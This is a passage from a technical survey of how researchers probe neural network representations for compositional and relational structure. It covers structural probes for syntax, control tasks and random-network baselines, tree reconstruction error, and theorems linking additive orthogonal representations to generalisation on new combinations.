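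*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control task can only come from the probe. A random tag depends on the word's identity, which the network's vector usually contains, so the control score partly reflects the representation too. Random tags also guard against only one shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the likely shortcut was a state's position in a chain of reasoning, so one of the controls shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes, on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

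### Trees from distances

In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) looked for the structure of the whole sentence, rather than a property of single words such as part of speech. A dependency tree links each word to the word it depends on. In "cats chase dogs", both nouns depend on "chase", so each noun is one link from the verb and two from the other noun. Distance in the tree can differ greatly from distance in the text. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "store" is next to "was" but four links from it, while "chef" is only one link from it.

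The structural probe learns a matrix $B$ and measures distances between word vectors after applying it:

$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2=\|B(h_i-h_j)\|^2$$

Training chooses the $B$ that brings these squared distances closest to the tree distances $d_{T_\ell}$:

$$\min_B\sum_{\ell}\frac{1}{|s_\ell|^2}\sum_{i,j}\left|d_{T_\ell}(w_i,w_j)-d_B(h_i,h_j)^2\right|$$

The outer sum runs over sentences and the inner one over pairs of words, and $|s_\ell|$ is the length of sentence $\ell$. The same $B$ has to work for every sentence. The researcher gets a tree for a new sentence by joining all its words with the set of links that has the smallest total distance.

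Hewitt and Manning squared the distances because this worked better in practice. The reason may be that squared distances can match any tree. If "chase" is at (0, 0), "cats" at (1, 0) and "dogs" at (0, 1), the squared distances are 1, 1 and 2, as in the tree. Any tree fits in this way if each link has its own direction at right angles to all the others. Ordinary distances can't match a tree in which a word has three dependents. Each dependent must be 1 from the head and 2 from the other dependents, so the head has to lie halfway between every pair of them. That would put two dependents at the same point, when they should be 2 apart.

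| Source of the tree | Links correct |
|---|---|
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |
| ELMo, first layer | 77.0% |
| Untrained recurrent layer on ELMo's word vectors | 59.8% |
| Linking each word to the next | 48.9% |
| ELMo's word vectors without context | 26.8% |

BERT is a transformer that Google released in 2018. Vectors in the large version have 1,024 entries, but the probe needed no more than 64 to 128 dimensions after the transformation, so the tree takes up a small part of the space.

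A tree is compositional because it specifies which words combine, but the probe recovers it from a table of distances, which is relational data. In the small example above, both descriptions fit the same three points, because the distances match the tree and each word's position is the sum of the links leading to it from the verb. The probe's success therefore doesn't favour either description.

The result also doesn't fully show either kind of structure. The distances match the tree only after researchers fit $B$ to annotated sentences, so they aren't simply the distances the network already had. The tree relates words and doesn't provide a vector for a phrase, so the result doesn't show whether the network computes a phrase's vector from the vectors of its parts.

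The probe can't distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats", because both sentences link the same words. Hewitt and Manning trained a second probe to read each word's depth in the tree, but "cats" and "dogs" have the same depth in both sentences. The later Polar Probe also reads each link's direction and its type, such as subject or object.

In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) tested the structural and Polar probes on BERT-large and two larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. Accuracy on the link between subject and verb fell by about 40 percentage points when adverbs put the two words three places apart. The probes also did worse on deeply nested links, and on the deepest ones they did about as well as the untransformed vectors. Overall, though, the probes were far more accurate than the baselines.

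The predictability of the words made little difference to the probes' performance, which suggests that the probes don't depend on familiar phrases. However, Diego-Simón and colleagues also cite a 2021 finding by Rowan Maudslay and Ryan Cotterell that this performance doesn't carry over to sentences made of nonsense words, as in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". So the probes may work on unpredictable words but still rely on which words are used. The choice of grammar also matters. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) describes a comparison of two ways of drawing dependency trees, in which BERT and ELMo fitted one better than the other in most languages.

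### Present but not necessarily used

Even if a network's vectors contain a tree, later layers may not use it. Hewitt and Manning suggested that tree distances could explain how a model makes a verb agree with its subject when other nouns come between them. If so, we might expect models with more accurate trees to be better at grammar.

In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) compared probe scores with accuracy on BLiMP for 32 transformers with up to 8 billion parameters. BLiMP is a set of 67,000 sentence pairs in which one sentence is acceptable and the other is not, and a model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability. The structural probe's scores accounted for only about 5% of the variation in overall BLiMP accuracy, which is not statistically significant, and they did not predict accuracy on subject–verb agreement at all.

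The only significant correlation was for words like "herself", which must agree with an earlier noun. But a control probe that measured only similarity between words, not syntax, also correlated strongly with one of the grammar tests, so Agarwal and colleagues doubt that the correlation means much. In single sentences from four of the hardest tests, the probe's success in finding the crucial link agreed with the model's success on the pair only 40–60% of the time.

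This is good evidence that a probe score is a poor substitute for testing a model's grammar, but weaker evidence that models don't use the trees. The overall BLiMP scores spanned only about ten percentage points, which leaves little variation to explain, and two models with equally accurate trees could differ in how well they use them. Settling whether models use the trees would require intervening on their internal states.

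### Why a random network can also pass

A control task replaces the labels with random ones. Researchers can also replace the network with an untrained copy that has random parameters. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) argue that if the untrained network has enough units, a linear probe will succeed on it too.

Suppose each entry of a vector is a random nonlinear function of the input. If a property depends on the input smoothly enough, it equals a weighted average of infinitely many such functions. A real vector has only $d$ of them, but these act like the sample in an opinion poll, and a larger sample brings the average closer to the true value. For $k$ properties, some linear probe has a mean squared error of at most $\epsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, whenever

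$$d\ge\frac{kK^2R^2}{\epsilon\delta}$$

Here $K$ limits the size of the random functions, and $R$ measures how hard it is to build the properties out of them. Halving the permitted error doubles the required number of entries. The argument involves no learning. A complicated property may require vectors with far more entries than those of any real network.

High probe accuracy is therefore compatible with two very different representations. In what Kutluozen and colleagues call a linear world model, the vector is mostly a linear function of the properties, or factors, in question:

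$$f(x)=Wz(x)+\mu+\varepsilon(x)$$

In one kind of representation, the vector $f(x)$ for an input $x$ is made up of a constant $\mu$, a part that depends on the factors $z(x)$, and a small remainder $\varepsilon(x)$. In the alternative, a kernel machine, the remainder is most of the vector, and the factors are one readout among many. Yao and colleagues distinguish three claims within the linear representation hypothesis. An accurate probe directly supports only the claim that a weighted sum of the vector's entries recovers the property.

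### Three further diagnostics

Kutluozen and colleagues propose three ways to tell these cases apart. The first, reverse predictivity, turns the probe around and predicts the vector from the factors:

$$R^2_{\text{rev}}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)-W_{\text{rev}}z(x)-\mu\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f\|^2}$$

Suppose a vector has 200 entries with equal variance. Two are the factors, and the other 198 are uncorrelated with them. A probe recovers both factors perfectly from the vector, even though they account for only 1% of its variance. The reverse fit predicts the vector from the factors, which matches how composition builds a whole from its parts.

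Reverse predictivity has an upper limit. A linear function of 12 factors can vary in at most 12 directions, so it can't explain more variance than the vectors have along their 12 most variable directions. Dividing the score by this limit makes networks easier to compare.

Spectral concentration measures whether those leading directions reflect the factors. The researcher rescales the directions to equal variance, then averages the share of each direction's variance that the factors predict linearly. The last diagnostic is transfer to new conditions, in which the researcher trains an ordinary probe on one kind of input and tests it on another.

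Kutluozen and colleagues checked the diagnostics on simulated data with two known factors, each a random number between −1 and 1. They passed the two numbers through 256 fixed random cosine functions and fed the results to a small network with vectors of 1,024 entries. They trained the network, with or without weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), so that a linear readout could recover the two numbers. They also tested an untrained network. To test transfer, they trained the probe on points near the centre of the range and tested it on points further out.

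| | Trained with weight decay | Trained without weight decay | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Reverse predictivity | 0.99 | 0.78 | about 0.2 |
| Spectral concentration | close to 1 | close to 1 | 0.71 |
| Transfer | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.89 |

The ordinary probe doesn't distinguish between any of these networks. Kutluozen and colleagues suggest that weight decay matters because a readout needs large weights to recover factors that account for little of the variance, so penalising those weights pushes the network to give the factors a larger share. At this width, only reverse predictivity clearly separates all three networks. The other two diagnostics separate random from trained networks better at smaller widths.

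### Six vision transformers

For a more realistic test, Kutluozen and colleagues drew 10,000 scenes of four people and two animals in varying positions, and rendered each scene in an underwater style and a Western style. The factors were the 12 position coordinates. They compared six pretrained vision transformers with randomly initialised copies. Each cell below gives the score with pretrained weights first and the score with random weights second. Transfer is the correlation between predicted and true positions when the probe was trained on the other style.

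| Model | Ordinary probe | Reverse predictivity | Spectral concentration | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.26 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.03 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
| DINOv3, base | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.03 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3, large | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.24 / 0.02 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
| DINOv2, base | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.22 / 0.03 | 0.26 / 0.04 | 0.34 / 0.07 |
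| DeiT, base | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.23 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.02 |
| CLIP, base | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.34 / 0.31 |

Randomly initialized networks of this size only partly pass the ordinary probe, so training clearly helps. It helps far more with reverse predictivity, where the trained models score roughly seven to eleven times as high as the random ones. But the trained models still reach only 26–38% of their ceilings, so most of the variance in their leading directions reflects something other than position. The larger DINOv3 models do at least as well as the smallest one on an ordinary probe, but the positions account for a smaller share of their variance. A probe trained on CLIP transfers between styles hardly better than one trained on a randomly initialized copy of it.

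Simpler pictures gave less consistent results. On dSprites, a dataset of single shapes on a plain background, the random copy of DINOv3 base had a reverse predictivity of 0.61, against 0.09 for the trained model. Position and size account for much of the pixel variation in pictures like these, so a random network can score highly if its representation stays close to the pixels. In two of the six comparisons on simple datasets, changing how the factors were turned into numbers changed whether the trained or the random network scored higher.

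High scores on these diagnostics are therefore necessary but not sufficient for a linear world model of the chosen factors. Low scores don't rule out other kinds of encoding. For example, a network could represent the days of the week perfectly by arranging them in a circle, yet the numbers 1 to 7 would predict its vectors poorly.

On the simple datasets, Kutluozen and colleagues trained probes on half the combinations of two factors and tested them on the other half. On MPI3D, one of these datasets, DINOv3 base scored 0.85 on both familiar and new combinations, but its random copy also scored the same on both, at 0.61. A linear probe can't memorise combinations because it has no separate term for each one. Passing this test is therefore much weaker evidence of compositional structure than a network producing the right answer itself.

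Kutluozen and colleagues found that a linear probe on DINOv3 base recovered a cartoon face's geometry almost perfectly when it was the only face in the picture. With two faces, $R^2$ stayed below about 0.45 for every property. They conclude that the model doesn't reliably bind properties to faces under a single linear readout. But they labelled the faces from left to right, so predicting each face's properties also required identifying which face was further left. A nonlinear probe might have done better.

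### From images to language

Kutluozen and colleagues did not test language models, so applying their results to probes for grammar is an inference. The argument about random features doesn't depend on images, however, and in older experiments on language the result depended on the task. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe got 96.3% of parts of speech right using an untrained recurrent layer on top of ELMo's word vectors, almost as many as with ELMo's trained layers. For parse trees, the same kind of untrained layer scored 17 points lower than ELMo. An accurate probe for part of speech is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned to use context, while an accurate probe for parse trees is stronger.

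Reverse predictivity may be harder to interpret for language because nobody has a complete list of the factors in a sentence, as they do for a drawn scene. A language model's vectors must also encode the topic, the style and whatever else helps predict the next word, so grammatical role alone would probably account for little of the variance in any good model. Comparing a trained model with an untrained copy, using the same sentences and factors, would be more informative.

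## Scores for how well parts predict the whole

A linear probe recovers one part of a whole from the whole's vector. Composition builds the whole from its parts, so a more direct test is to predict the whole's vector from vectors for its parts. The researcher chooses a rule for combining vectors, finds the part vectors that best reproduce the network's vectors under that rule, and measures the remaining error.

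### Tree reconstruction error

Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, turned this recipe into a general score. It applies when the researcher already knows how each input is built up, for example that a picture of a blue circle combines "blue" and "circle". The researcher chooses a distance $\delta$ and a combining operation $*$, and gives each basic part $d_i$ an adjustable vector $\eta_i$. The predicted vectors are then

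$$\hat f_\eta(d_i)=\eta_i,\qquad \hat f_\eta(\langle d,d'\rangle)=\hat f_\eta(d)*\hat f_\eta(d')$$

A search finds the part vectors $\eta^*$ that bring these predictions closest to the network's own vectors $f(x_i)$. Tree reconstruction error (TRE) is the average distance that remains:

$$\text{TRE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta\big(f(x_i),\hat f_{\eta^*}(d_i)\big)$$

The part vectors don't have to come from the network, so the score can be used on a vision model, which has no vector for "blue" without an object.

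In the earlier arrangement of four pictures, the blue circle is slightly out of line with the other three. If $*$ is addition and $\delta$ is straight-line distance, one best choice of part vectors is red = (−0.025, −0.025), blue = (0.025, 1.025), square = (0, 0) and circle = (1.05, 0.05).

| Picture | Network's vector | Sum of part vectors | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | (0, 0) | (−0.025, −0.025) | 0.035 |
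| Red circle | (1, 0) | (1.025, 0.025) | 0.035 |
| Blue square | (0, 1) | (0.025, 1.025) | 0.035 |
| Blue circle | (1.1, 1.1) | (1.075, 1.075) | 0.035 |

Other choices divide the error differently among the pictures, but none brings the average below 0.035. Moving the blue circle to (1, 1) would reduce the TRE to zero. If the blue circle and the blue square then swapped places, the TRE would be 0.5, even though the four points would be the same.

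The researcher has to fix the operation in advance, or at least restrict it to a family such as linear maps. Otherwise the score is trivial in the same way as the formal definition. Andreas proves that if no two inputs have the same analysis into parts, some operation always brings the TRE to zero.

The right operation depends on the material. Because addition ignores order, Andreas used $A\theta+B\theta'$ for pairs of coloured shapes, where the matrices $A$ and $B$ treat the two inputs differently and the search fits them along with the part vectors. (DISCOVER, a method that fits role-and-filler codes to a network's vectors, is another way to keep track of which part goes where.)

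To compare the score with human judgments, Andreas trained word2vec-style vectors on 250 million words of newspaper text, treating some two-word phrases as single units. People had rated how far the meaning of each phrase follows from its words, with "graduate student" near the top and "gravy train" near the bottom. With addition as the operation, phrases with a lower TRE tended to have higher ratings, but the rank correlation was only −0.34. "Application form", "polo shirt" and "research project" had the lowest errors, and "fine line", "lip service" and "nest egg" had the highest.

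### Low error and good generalisation

Andreas also tested whether a low TRE goes with success on new combinations. He trained 100 pairs of networks in which a speaker saw two objects and sent a string of characters, and a listener had to name both objects' attributes. A third of the possible object pairs never occurred in training. Lower TRE in the messages went with a smaller gap between the reward on familiar and new object pairs (correlation 0.50), but also with a lower reward overall (correlation 0.57).

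Many of the low-error languages were useless. For example, a speaker that always sends the same message has a TRE of zero, because one set of part vectors reproduces the message perfectly. Its performance also doesn't drop on new pairs, since it's equally bad on the old ones. A low TRE isn't necessary for generalisation either. Two of the languages had errors of 4.30 and 2.96 but still had rewards of 0.61 and 0.59 on new pairs.

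Sums also fit some networks' vectors more easily than others', whatever the parts are. Sylvain, Petrini and Hjelm (2019), in *Locality and Compositionality in Zero-Shot Learning*, corrected for this by dividing the TRE by the error for randomly assigned attributes, much as Hewitt and Liang compared real tags with random ones. Sylvain and colleagues trained image networks in several ways and tested them on classes absent from training, using lists of attributes such as wing colour.

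The corrected error correlated with accuracy at −0.90 for bird species, −0.60 for animals and −0.30 for scenes. The researchers suggest that the link was weakest for scenes because the attribute lists were averages over a class, so a given picture might not show the listed attributes. However, the networks' training methods ranged from predicting labels to reconstructing pixels. Networks trained with some methods may simply have learned more about the attributes, which would both lower the error and raise the accuracy.

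### Phrases that keep the same vector

TRE requires the researcher to supply the correct analysis of each input. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections*, avoid this by searching for the tree as well. If a network builds sentences strictly from the bottom up, its vector for "red apples" depends only on those two words and is the same in every sentence. They therefore measure how much the context changes each phrase's vector:

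$$\text{SCI}(S,p)=d(v_p^S,\tilde v_p)$$

Here $v_p^S$ is the sum of the final vectors of the words in phrase $p$ when the network reads the whole sentence $S$. The vector $\tilde v_p$ comes from a second run in which the words in the phrase can't attend to words outside it. In practice, this restriction starts only after a certain layer, so some outside context can still affect $\tilde v_p$. The distance $d$ is one minus the cosine similarity.

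For "red apples are delicious", the method computes this number for every stretch of words. It then looks for a way to bracket the sentence into pairs, such as [[red apples] [are delicious]], that keeps the total low. The tree score is the difference between this total and the average total for random trees. Without that comparison, a network that ignored context altogether would count as highly tree-like, even though every tree would fit it equally well.

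Murty and colleagues prove that the lowest possible total is an upper bound on the error of the best tree-structured imitation of the network. The proof uses an imitation large enough to output $\tilde v_p$ for every phrase. Its error equals that total, so the best imitation's error can't be higher. But such an imitation could store its phrase vectors in a lookup table, so the bound doesn't require a short rule for combining "red" with "apples". A good tree score therefore shows only that phrases keep roughly the same vectors across contexts.

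The experiments used transformers with encoders of two, four or six layers, trained on COGS, on a version of Hupkes and colleagues' string-editing language, and on GeoQuery, a set of questions about American geography. The tree score rose during training in seven of eight encoders. On COGS and the string language, the trees also grew more like the correct grammatical ones, partly because the researchers chose the layer where the block starts by how well the resulting trees matched the grammar.

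They also added noise to the input vector of one word and measured the effect on another. In six of the eight encoders, noise had a larger effect when the two words belonged to the same phrase than when they didn't, even when the distance between the words was the same. The difference was small when the phrases came from random trees. The trees thus reflect how information moves through most of these networks.

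When the encoders instead learned to fill in missing words, which is closer to how language models learn, the tree scores rose in only some of them and the trees did not get closer to the correct grammar. Murty and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of text. Strict independence from context would also be a strange goal for a language model, because the meanings of words like "bank" and "it" depend on context.

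For two of the datasets, they saved copies of the four-layer network throughout training and compared each copy's accuracy on new combinations with other measurements. The tree score correlated with this accuracy better than accuracy on ordinary test sentences did. On the string language, ordinary accuracy predicted the results perfectly. The copies came from only five training runs per dataset, and several of the quantities rise during training, so some correlation was expected. The comparison with ordinary accuracy is more useful than the correlation alone, because it suggests how to choose between two copies that do equally well on familiar sentences.

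### Book, store and bookstore

Compound words offer a simple test for models that turn a text into a single vector. Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025), in *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, took 8,956 English compounds, such as "bookstore" and "dumbbell", and obtained vectors for each compound and its two parts. They used embedding models from Google, Mistral and OpenAI, along with BERT. With $u$ and $v$ for the vectors of the parts, they compared six ways of predicting the vector of the compound:

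- simple addition, $u+v$
- weighted addition, $\alpha u+\beta v$
- multiplication of $u$ and $v$ entry by entry
- dilation, $(u\cdot u)v+(\lambda-1)(u\cdot v)u$, which stretches $v$ in the direction of $u$
- ridge regression, a linear map from both vectors to the compound's vector, with a penalty on large weights
- a neural network with two hidden layers.

The table gives the average cosine between the predicted and the actual vector.

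| | Google | Mistral | OpenAI | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.852 | 0.854 | 0.609 | 0.891 |
| Weighted addition | 0.854 | 0.856 | 0.609 | 0.891 |
| Multiplication | −0.038 | −0.042 | 0.001 | −0.610 |
| Dilation | 0.854 | 0.856 | 0.607 | 0.891 |
| Ridge regression | 0.922 | 0.914 | 0.767 | 0.932 |
| Neural network | 0.865 | 0.854 | 0.673 | 0.932 |

Ridge regression, a linear map, did best, tying with the more flexible neural network on BERT. Simple addition has no parameters to fit, but it reached 89% of ridge regression's average cosine on the three newer models.

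Nagar and colleagues conclude that BERT is the least compositional of the four models, although it has the highest cosines in the table. Any two BERT vectors tend to be similar, so a high cosine is weak evidence of compositionality. The researchers therefore compared each set of cosines with the cosines between 1,000 random pairs of compounds, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Leaving out multiplication, the divergences were 0.29–0.50 for BERT and 0.818–0.831 for the other models.

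Those last values seem to be at the measure's upper limit. One common version of the measure, the square root of the divergence in natural logarithms, can't exceed 0.833. If the researchers used that version, the scores show only that the predictions almost never overlap with random pairs, and small differences between the scores mean nothing.

Random pairs are also a weak baseline. "Bookstore" contains "book" and "store", so its vector could resemble their sum just because the text is similar. Comparing "houseboat" with "boathouse" would be a harder test, because addition makes the same prediction for both. Nagar and colleagues ran a somewhat harder test with phrases such as "red ball". In the Google and Mistral models, the vector for "red ball" was closest to that of "red-colored ball", followed by the sum of "red" and "ball". The individual words and the paraphrase "ball is red-colored"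 were farther away.

They also invented 10,000 compounds, such as "zoodough" and "hemnut". With Mistral's model, the average cosine for addition was 0.862 for these and 0.854 for the real compounds. They infer that compositionality comes from the models' architecture and not from their training data. That doesn't follow, because the models had learned about "zoo" and "dough" in training even if they had never seen "zoodough". An untrained copy of the model would be the proper comparison.

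The similar scores may count against the test. A "dumbbell" isn't a kind of bell, so a model that has learned the word's meaning should place it further from the sum of its parts than it places an invented compound with no meaning of its own. An average over thousands of compounds can hide such cases, so Andreas's comparison with ratings of individual phrases is more informative.

### Homomorphism error

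An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, tried to connect this kind of score with generalisation in small transformers. They trained the models on a language like SCAN. Their homomorphism error for modifiers is

$$\text{HE}^{\text{mod}}=\mathbb{E}\big[d\big(\Phi(m(e)),\ \star^m(\Phi(e))\big)\big]$$

Here $\Phi$ gives the vector at some layer, $e$ is an expression such as "jump", $m$ is a modifier such as "twice", and $\star^m$ is an operator fitted to predict the vector for "jump twice". The prediction error is averaged across three types of operator: linear, bilinear (which multiply entries of the two input vectors) and small neural networks.

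In the main experiment, the models trained on commands with at most two actions and up to 15 meaningless words, such as "foo", added at random places as noise. The test commands had 5 to 12 actions and no noise. As the noise increased, average accuracy fell from about 47% to 42%, and the modifier error rose from about 0.002 to 0.012. A quadratic curve relating average accuracy to average error had an $R^2$ of 0.73, and a cubic curve fit no better.

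This result is weaker than it sounds because the curves fit at most 16 averages, which span five percentage points. The amount of noise also affects both quantities, so they could move together even if neither influenced the other. The test commands are also much longer than the training commands, so accuracy on them reflects the ability to handle new lengths at least as much as the ability to recombine words.

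The more serious problem is how An and Du obtain the vector for the whole. They don't take it from a separate point in the network. They define it as the mean of the vectors for the two parts:

$$h_{m(e)}=\tfrac{1}{2}(h_e+h_m)$$

An operator that receives both $h_e$ and $h_m$ can predict the target perfectly by averaging them, for any network, even one with random parameters. The measured error is above zero, but that could be because the fitting was incomplete or because some of the operators can't express an average. In one version of the formula, the operator receives only $h_e$. The error then depends on how well the vector for "jump" predicts the vector for "twice" beside it, and noise words might well disturb that prediction. Neither version tests whether the network forms a vector for "jump twice" by a regular operation.

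An and Du also trained the network to reduce the modifier error along with the prediction error. The modifier error fell ($p=1.1\times10^{-4}$), and accuracy on the long commands rose across five random seeds ($p=0.023$). The rise in accuracy is some evidence that the added term helps. But since averaging fits any network, the term may help in some way unrelated to composition, for example by keeping the vectors small. Comparing it with a plain penalty on vector size would help settle this.

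### Why new combinations might require right angles

Instead of looking for correlations, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, try to derive the structure that a generalising network must have. They consider a fixed network that turns pictures into vectors, and linear readouts that researchers train on those vectors, one for each concept such as colour or shape. They set three conditions:

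- **Divisibility:** for every combination of concept values, some region of the vector space makes the readouts give exactly that combination.
- **Transferability:** readouts trained on any permitted selection of combinations classify all the others correctly.
- **Stability:** readouts trained on different permitted selections assign the same probabilities to every picture.

The theorem covers $k$ concepts with two values each. The permitted selections are either all those with $2^{k-1}+1$ combinations, or all those that consist of one combination and the $k$ others that differ from it in a single concept. If gradient descent trains the readouts with the usual cross-entropy loss, the three conditions imply that

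$$z_c=\sum_{i=1}^{k}u_{i,c_i}\qquad\text{and}\qquad (u_{i,1}-u_{i,0})\perp(u_{j,1}-u_{j,0})\ \text{ for } i\ne j$$

The vector $z_c$ for a combination $c$ is a sum of one vector per concept, and the step that changes one concept is at right angles to the step that changes any other.

The proof starts from the known fact that, when a flat boundary can separate two classes, this kind of training by gradient descent approaches the boundary with the widest gap on either side. Only the points nearest to that boundary, called support vectors, determine where it lies. Stability then forces every training point to be a support vector, so all the red pictures are equally far from the colour boundary, and so are all the blue ones. Changing the shape in a picture therefore can't change its colour score.

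Switching a concept therefore always adds the same vector, so each representation is a sum of one vector per concept. The boundary that separates red from blue by the widest margin is perpendicular to the step from red to blue. Changing the shape doesn't affect the colour score, so the shape step is parallel to that boundary and perpendicular to the colour step.

The four pictures also show why the angle between the shape and colour steps matters. The earlier map put red square at (0, 0), red circle at (1, 0), blue square at (1, 1) and blue circle at (2, 1). These vectors are perfectly additive, but the two steps are at 45 degrees. If we train a colour readout on every picture except the red circle, and put its boundary in the middle of the widest gap between red and blue, the boundary is the line $x+y=1$. The red circle lies exactly on that line, so the readout doesn't classify it as either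 colour. If the blue pictures were at (0, 1) and (1, 1) instead, the boundary would be $y=0.5$, and the red circle would be on the correct side.

The theorem depends largely on stability, a very strict condition. In the earlier example, where the blue circle was at (1.1, 1.1), the vectors are not exactly additive. Yet widest-gap readouts trained on any three of those pictures classify the fourth correctly for both colour and shape. They fail only on stability, because the boundaries shift slightly depending on which three pictures are used. The "requires" in the title therefore means that generalisation with perfectly consistent probabilities requires this geometry, while correct answers alone do not. Uselis and colleagues describe stability as an idealisation and suggest relaxing it in future work.

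They also show that, in the same two-valued setting, additive vectors at right angles are sufficient for generalisation. They prove that reading off $k$ concepts requires at least $k$ dimensions, however many values each concept has.

### How close CLIP, SigLIP and DINO come

Uselis and colleagues tested how well this additive model fits many versions of CLIP and SigLIP, which learn from images paired with text, and DINO, which learns from images alone. They estimated the vector for each concept value by averaging the representations of all images that share it, then measured $R^2$, the fraction of variance that sums of these vectors explain. An $R^2$ of 1 would mean that the representations are exactly additive.

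The models scored 0.4–0.6 on three datasets, compared with 0.12–0.42 for a randomly initialised network. The average cosine between steps for different concepts was about 0.09–0.12 (0 would be a right angle), compared with 0.32 for the random network. Training therefore brings these models closer to the predicted geometry, but much of the variance remains unexplained.

These scores aren't comparable with the reverse predictivities that Kutluozen and colleagues found in similar vision models, because Uselis and colleagues kept only the directions that their linear readouts use, rescaled them to equal variance, and gave each concept value its own vector.

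They then trained linear readouts on 10% of the combinations and tested them on others. In all three datasets, models with more additive vectors were more accurate on the new combinations, and the random network was consistently among the worst on both additivity and accuracy. This is better evidence than the correlation in An and Du's experiment, because it covers many independently trained models and the additivity score could easily have been zero. However, the same readouts determine both the accuracy and the directions in which the researchers measure additivity, so poorly fitted readouts could lower both. The accuracy also measures how well newly trained readouts identify one concept at a time, so, as with other probes, it doesn't show what the model itself does with the combination.

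### When additive structure is not enough

The easiest test of a new combination is to read off its parts, such as its colour and shape. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, study tasks whose answer depends on how the parts go together. They start with well-organised representations, in which the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many parts they share. They then train a kernel model on these, which in effect keeps the representation fixed and learns only a linear readout. Such models approximate the behaviour of very wide neural networks under certain kinds of training.

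Their main theorem says that the output of such a model is always a sum with one term for each part and one for each combination of parts that occurred in training. For inputs with two parts, this means

$$f(z_1,z_2)=f_1(z_1)+f_2(z_2)+f_{12}(z_1,z_2)$$

on the training data. A new pair has no learned $f_{12}$, so the output for it is just $f_1(z_1)+f_2(z_2)$.

If a model's output for an unseen pair is the sum of one value for each item, the model cannot make some simple inferences. Suppose it has to learn which items belong together, inferring A = C from A = B and B = C. Suppose also that A and C are in one group, D and F are in another, and the pairs AC, DF, AF and DC are all absent from training. The output should be high for AC and DF and low for AF and DC. But the outputs for AC and DF add up to $f_1(A)+f_2(C)+f_1(D)+f_2(F)$, and the outputs for AF and DC add up to the same total, so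 no choice of values can make the first two both high and the other two both low. The model can still rank items, because its answer to "is A greater than C?" can be a value for A minus a value for C.

Even on tasks that a sum can solve, the model may not find the right one. Lippl and Stachenfeld describe a task in which each item stands for a hidden number and the model has to output the sum of two. The training data contain every pair in which at least one item belongs to a chosen set of $p$ items. If the hidden numbers average zero, both overall and in the chosen set, the output for a new pair is the correct answer multiplied by

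$$m=\frac{pS}{1+(p-2)S}$$

Here $S$ measures how strongly the representation encodes each part on its own. $S$ is 0.5 when the representation is purely additive and lower when it also encodes specific pairs. With $S=0.4$ and $p=1$, $m$ is 0.67, so the model outputs about 4.7 for 3 + 4. Raising $p$ to 3 increases $m$ to 0.86.

The shortfall arises because training favours small weights spread over every feature that helps fit the training data. Some of the weight therefore goes to features for specific pairs, which contribute nothing for a new pair. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak. A purely additive representation has no leak, but a linear readout from it can't fit the training data on a task where the parts interact. A representation that encodes pairs can fit any training data, but it generalises less well on the tasks that a sum could solve.

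They also found what they call a shortcut bias. In one task, a context signal determines which of two features gives the answer. In the hardest version, the context alone was enough to get two thirds of the training examples right. Some models relied on this shortcut, memorised the remaining examples and got every new combination wrong, while others got every one right. The outcome depended on details such as the number of layers and the type of nonlinearity, although all the representations were compositional in the researchers' sense. This sensitivity may explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether well-separated representations help with generalisation.

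Ordinary deep networks behaved similarly. Lippl and Stachenfeld trained convolutional networks on pairs of handwritten digits placed side by side, and larger convolutional networks and vision transformers on pairs of photographs. On the addition task, the networks' answers for new pairs were roughly proportional to the correct ones but too close to zero, and they improved with more training combinations. On the hardest context task, accuracy on new combinations was below chance. Placing the two digits further apart made the digit networks' internal vectors encode specific pairs less strongly, and these networks also did better on addition.

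These results are consistent with those of Uselis and colleagues, who ask only for readouts that identify one concept at a time. Additive vectors at right angles are ideal for that. But a linear readout from a sum of part vectors can only add up one number per part, so it can't compute whether two parts match. To do this, a network needs further nonlinear steps or a representation that encodes how the parts relate. Lippl and Stachenfeld leave open whether large language models share these failures. Their theorem doesn't cover networks that change their representations substantially during training, as transformers can.

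## Similarity patterns within a language model

Tree reconstruction error requires dividing each input into parts, but a test for relational structure needs only a set of items and the distances between their representations. Those distances mean little on their own, so researchers compare them with a second set, such as people's judgements of how alike two colours look, or the distances among a different set of words in the same model.

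### Comparing two tables of distances

In 1970 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman argued that a mental representation doesn't have to resemble the thing it represents. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (Cowley, Lau and colleagues, 2026) cites their example that the representation of a square need not be square, but should be closer to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a green flash. Shepard and Chipman used the term second-order isomorphism for this match between the relations among representations and the relations among the things they represent.

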